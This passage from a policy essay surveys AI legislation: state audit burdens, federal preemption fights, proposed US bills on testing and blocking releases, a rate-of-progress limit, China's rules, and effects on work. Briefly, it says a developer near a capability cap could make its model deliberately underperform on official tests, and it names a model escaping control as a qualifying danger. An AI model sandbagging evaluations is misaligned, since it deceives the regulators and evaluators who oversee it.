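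Critics of these laws fear conflicting rules from state to state. This is a small problem for incident reports, because a developer that reports within 24 hours satisfies both California and New York. Audits could be a bigger problem. If 20 US states each required a separate annual audit costing $2 million, a developer would pay $40 million a year and might have to share its secrets with 20 auditors. A frontier developer could afford this, but most of the spending would add little safety. US states could avoid much of the waste by accepting each other's audits.

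A better objection, on democratic grounds, is that a strict law in Illinois can affect what people in Texas may use, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Illinois. Texans did not elect the Illinois legislature, and only Congress can decide for people in every state.

### Should federal law override them?

Congress could set a floor for AI regulation, which US states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It has moved a long way towards a floor. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to discourage US states from regulating AI for ten years. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had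 already faced considerable opposition to the proposal.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its override of state law was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. The coalition that wrote to the Senate also wanted strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

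Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their draft into the FRONTIER Act within seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. That version barred US states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a revised plan that would let federal law displace only weaker state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Obernolte had not agreed to it by early December. Anthropic has privately sent Congress a draft that would still override some state laws on these subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

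The democratic objection to state laws justifies a federal ceiling on them only if Congress sets adequate rules and keeps them up to date. A weak federal law that nobody amends for ten years would stop California from responding to new dangers without addressing those dangers itself. A ceiling that expired after two years unless Congress renewed it would reduce this risk, but a company that expected a long fight over renewal would get little of the certainty it wanted.

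### Who would test and who could stop a release

Three federal bills would now go much further than requiring transparency. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

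The table compares them with the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who would test a model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Federal regulator, which must approve each release |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary |
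| Gottheimer–Lawler | National Security Agency | Government, if it finishes its review in time |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

The bills also differ in the standards models must meet. FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would have to judge developers against something else, such as the companies' own policies. SAFE would have the government set the standards and would make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms outsiders. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

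Anthropic's draft would make it hard for the government to stop a release. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has been that serious. The government would also have to convince a judge. That requirement would have prevented a repeat of the June order, which is probably part of its appeal to Anthropic. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubted the government would ever use such a power and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

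SAFE's evaluators would examine models before a company uses them internally as well as before it releases them, because some of the worst incidents so far, including the break-in at the Australian health portal, began in internal tests. Evaluators who work inside a company may also notice things that an annual auditor would miss, but they may come to see its problems as the company does. The Federal Reserve keeps examiners in the largest American banks, and a review commissioned by its New York branch after the 2008 crisis found that they had been too deferential. Moving evaluators between developers every year or two would help reduce this risk.

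### A limit on how fast AI improves

SAFE is the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. Under it, CAISI could require developers to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would have to account for gains in efficiency. If CAISI let a developer double its training compute every year, and efficiency improved threefold a year as in the earlier example, the developer's effective compute would grow sixfold a year. To limit that growth to a doubling, CAISI would have to require the developer to cut its training compute by a third every year.

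A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but CAISI could check compliance only after a model was built. CAISI would also need to choose a measure that developers cannot easily manipulate. A company close to the limit would have a reason to make its model perform badly on the official test, so evaluators would need enough access to try to bring out the model's full abilities.

Although SAFE is a safety bill, this part of it could affect jobs, because workers and schools would have more time to adjust if models improved more slowly. Existing models would stay in use, though, as they would under a cap on training.

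Most of SAFE's duties would begin only 18 months after it became law. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It reported in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months in the most recent data.

Suppose the best model can do a one-day task when Congress passes the bill. Eighteen months later, the best model could do a six-day task at the slower rate, or one of about 23 days, more than a working month, at the faster rate. Neither trend is certain to continue, and a model that succeeds half the time at programming may be useless for other work. Even so, CAISI could easily spend 18 months writing standards for a kind of model that developers have replaced by the time it finishes.

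Some delay is unavoidable because a regulator has to hire staff, publish draft rules and listen to objections. The June order shows what happens when officials skip these steps. But duties that need no new standards could start much sooner. For example, a company can report an incident before anyone decides how safe a model must be. The separate AI Kill Switch Act gives the Department of Homeland Security just 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.

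The commerce secretary's emergency power under SAFE would take effect almost immediately, so for over a year the secretary could stop a model before the standards for judging it existed. This would be better than the June order because Congress would have granted the power openly, but developers would be nearly as unsure how to avoid having a model stopped.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to Lau and colleagues. To pass AI legislation, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, its supporters need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

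Congress has so far struggled to pass the AI bills it drafts. Committees approved 11 in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The new members have a reason to act, because 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). This is some evidence against the view that voters ignore AI until it is too late, although many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

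### China's rules

China has moved faster than any Western legislature. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, softened them after companies and scholars objected, and brought them into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public an AI service that can influence opinion.

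Much of the assessment concerns the model's output. The rules require content to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that generated criticism of the Communist Party would fail. The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have covered an accident in an internal test. Some of the American proposals would not have covered one either.

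China has also dealt with AI's effects on work, mostly outside its rules for frontier models. Since 2022, platforms that assign jobs by algorithm, for example to couriers, have had to protect workers' pay and rest. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man merely because AI had taken over his job. That is more protection than the translator in Chicago has, though arbitration helps only people who already have a job.

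Meanwhile, the government is promoting the changes it protects these workers from. Its August 2025 plan aims for more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

A government can evidently supervise AI companies closely and quickly when no opposition party or independent court constrains it. But that is little evidence that it will govern AI's effects on political power well. The Chinese rules protect the people who already hold that power, and citizens who object cannot vote for an alternative.

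### Do these measures cover slow effects?

Most rules aimed specifically at frontier models address misuse and accidents. The table below sorts the measures by whether they are in force and which slow effects they address.

| Measure | Status | Slow effects addressed |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute and CAISI | Operating | Some research on political persuasion; otherwise misuse and accidents |
| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | Ended | None |
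| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Harmful manipulation, which could affect politics |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Postponed | Hiring and management of workers; human oversight of decisions |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | In force or starting soon | None directly |
| China's rules on algorithms and generative AI | In force | Platform workers; political content, in the party's interest |
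| FRONTIER and MONITOR | Proposed | None directly |
| SAFE | Proposed | Pace of AI development; human control of AI research |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Disclosure of mass layoffs linked to AI |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline | Work, wealth and corporate power |

The British institute's research on persuasion shows how a testing body can add to knowledge of slow effects. Its researchers had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political questions with AI models, and found that training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive but also less accurate. A legislature could use this finding to write rules for election campaigns.

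The layoff disclosures come from the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The government would learn from them if a bank dismissed 2,000 clerks, but not if a bank stopped hiring graduates and let its clerks retire, which is closer to what the payroll data suggest is happening. A useful report would have to include how many beginners a company hires.

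According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner has proposed using money linked to AI data centres to fund retraining and grants to employers that keep their staff. He and the Republican senator Mike Rounds also want a commission to recommend how Congress should support workers. These proposals address work more directly than the safety bills do, although the commission could only advise.

The broadest American proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's permission to operate and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure those systems run on, or make employees train the systems that will replace them. Their boards would include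 representatives of workers and the public. A new tax would fund payments to citizens.

Jayapal's charter proposal accounts for slow effects, but it would also let Congress vote on whether each large AI company survives. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures granted corporate charters one at a time, and companies competed for them with favours and bribes. US states later replaced most of these votes with general rules that any company could meet. Jayapal could similarly keep the conditions of her charter but leave individual approvals to an independent authority. She would also have to define "AI company", which her outline does not do.

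The table understates what states do about slow effects, because it leaves out laws that don't mention AI. A German employer has to consult its elected works council about new technology whether or not it uses AI. Unemployment insurance, progressive taxes and competition law also apply whether or not AI is involved. A state with strong general laws and no AI statute may be better prepared for AI's effects on work and wealth than one with an elaborate AI statute and little social insurance.

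### Faults of states and faults of governments

The British, American and European authorities all depend on developers for information. Since these governments are otherwise very different, this fault probably comes from something they share. Laws and money can reduce the dependence, as the EU's right to examine models does, but they are unlikely to end it.

Governments can act quickly, as when China wrote rules in months and Lutnick stopped two models in a day. They are slow when they have to consult the public, persuade a majority and survive a challenge in court. The fast measures lacked much of this process, and the people they affected had little say.

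The secrecy and reversals of June 2026 are evidence about the Trump administration and a Congress that had left it with unsuitable laws, not about states in general. Still, any government can undo its predecessor's work, as Trump did when he revoked the order on reporting large training runs. Some instability comes with letting voters change policy, which is part of the argument for states governing AI.

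The reason governments have done so little about slow effects is less clear. They may be short-sighted, as their critics expect, or they may have lacked evidence. The first detailed evidence that young workers were falling behind appeared only in August 2025, whereas officials could see much earlier that a model might help someone hack a hospital. It would be sensible for a legislature to wait a year for better data on jobs, but if it still has neither the data nor a plan after five years, the critics will have a stronger case.

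Most governments have no record on frontier AI. The Philippine government's record will depend on whether it notices a decline in call-centre work early and whether the people who lose their jobs get any help.
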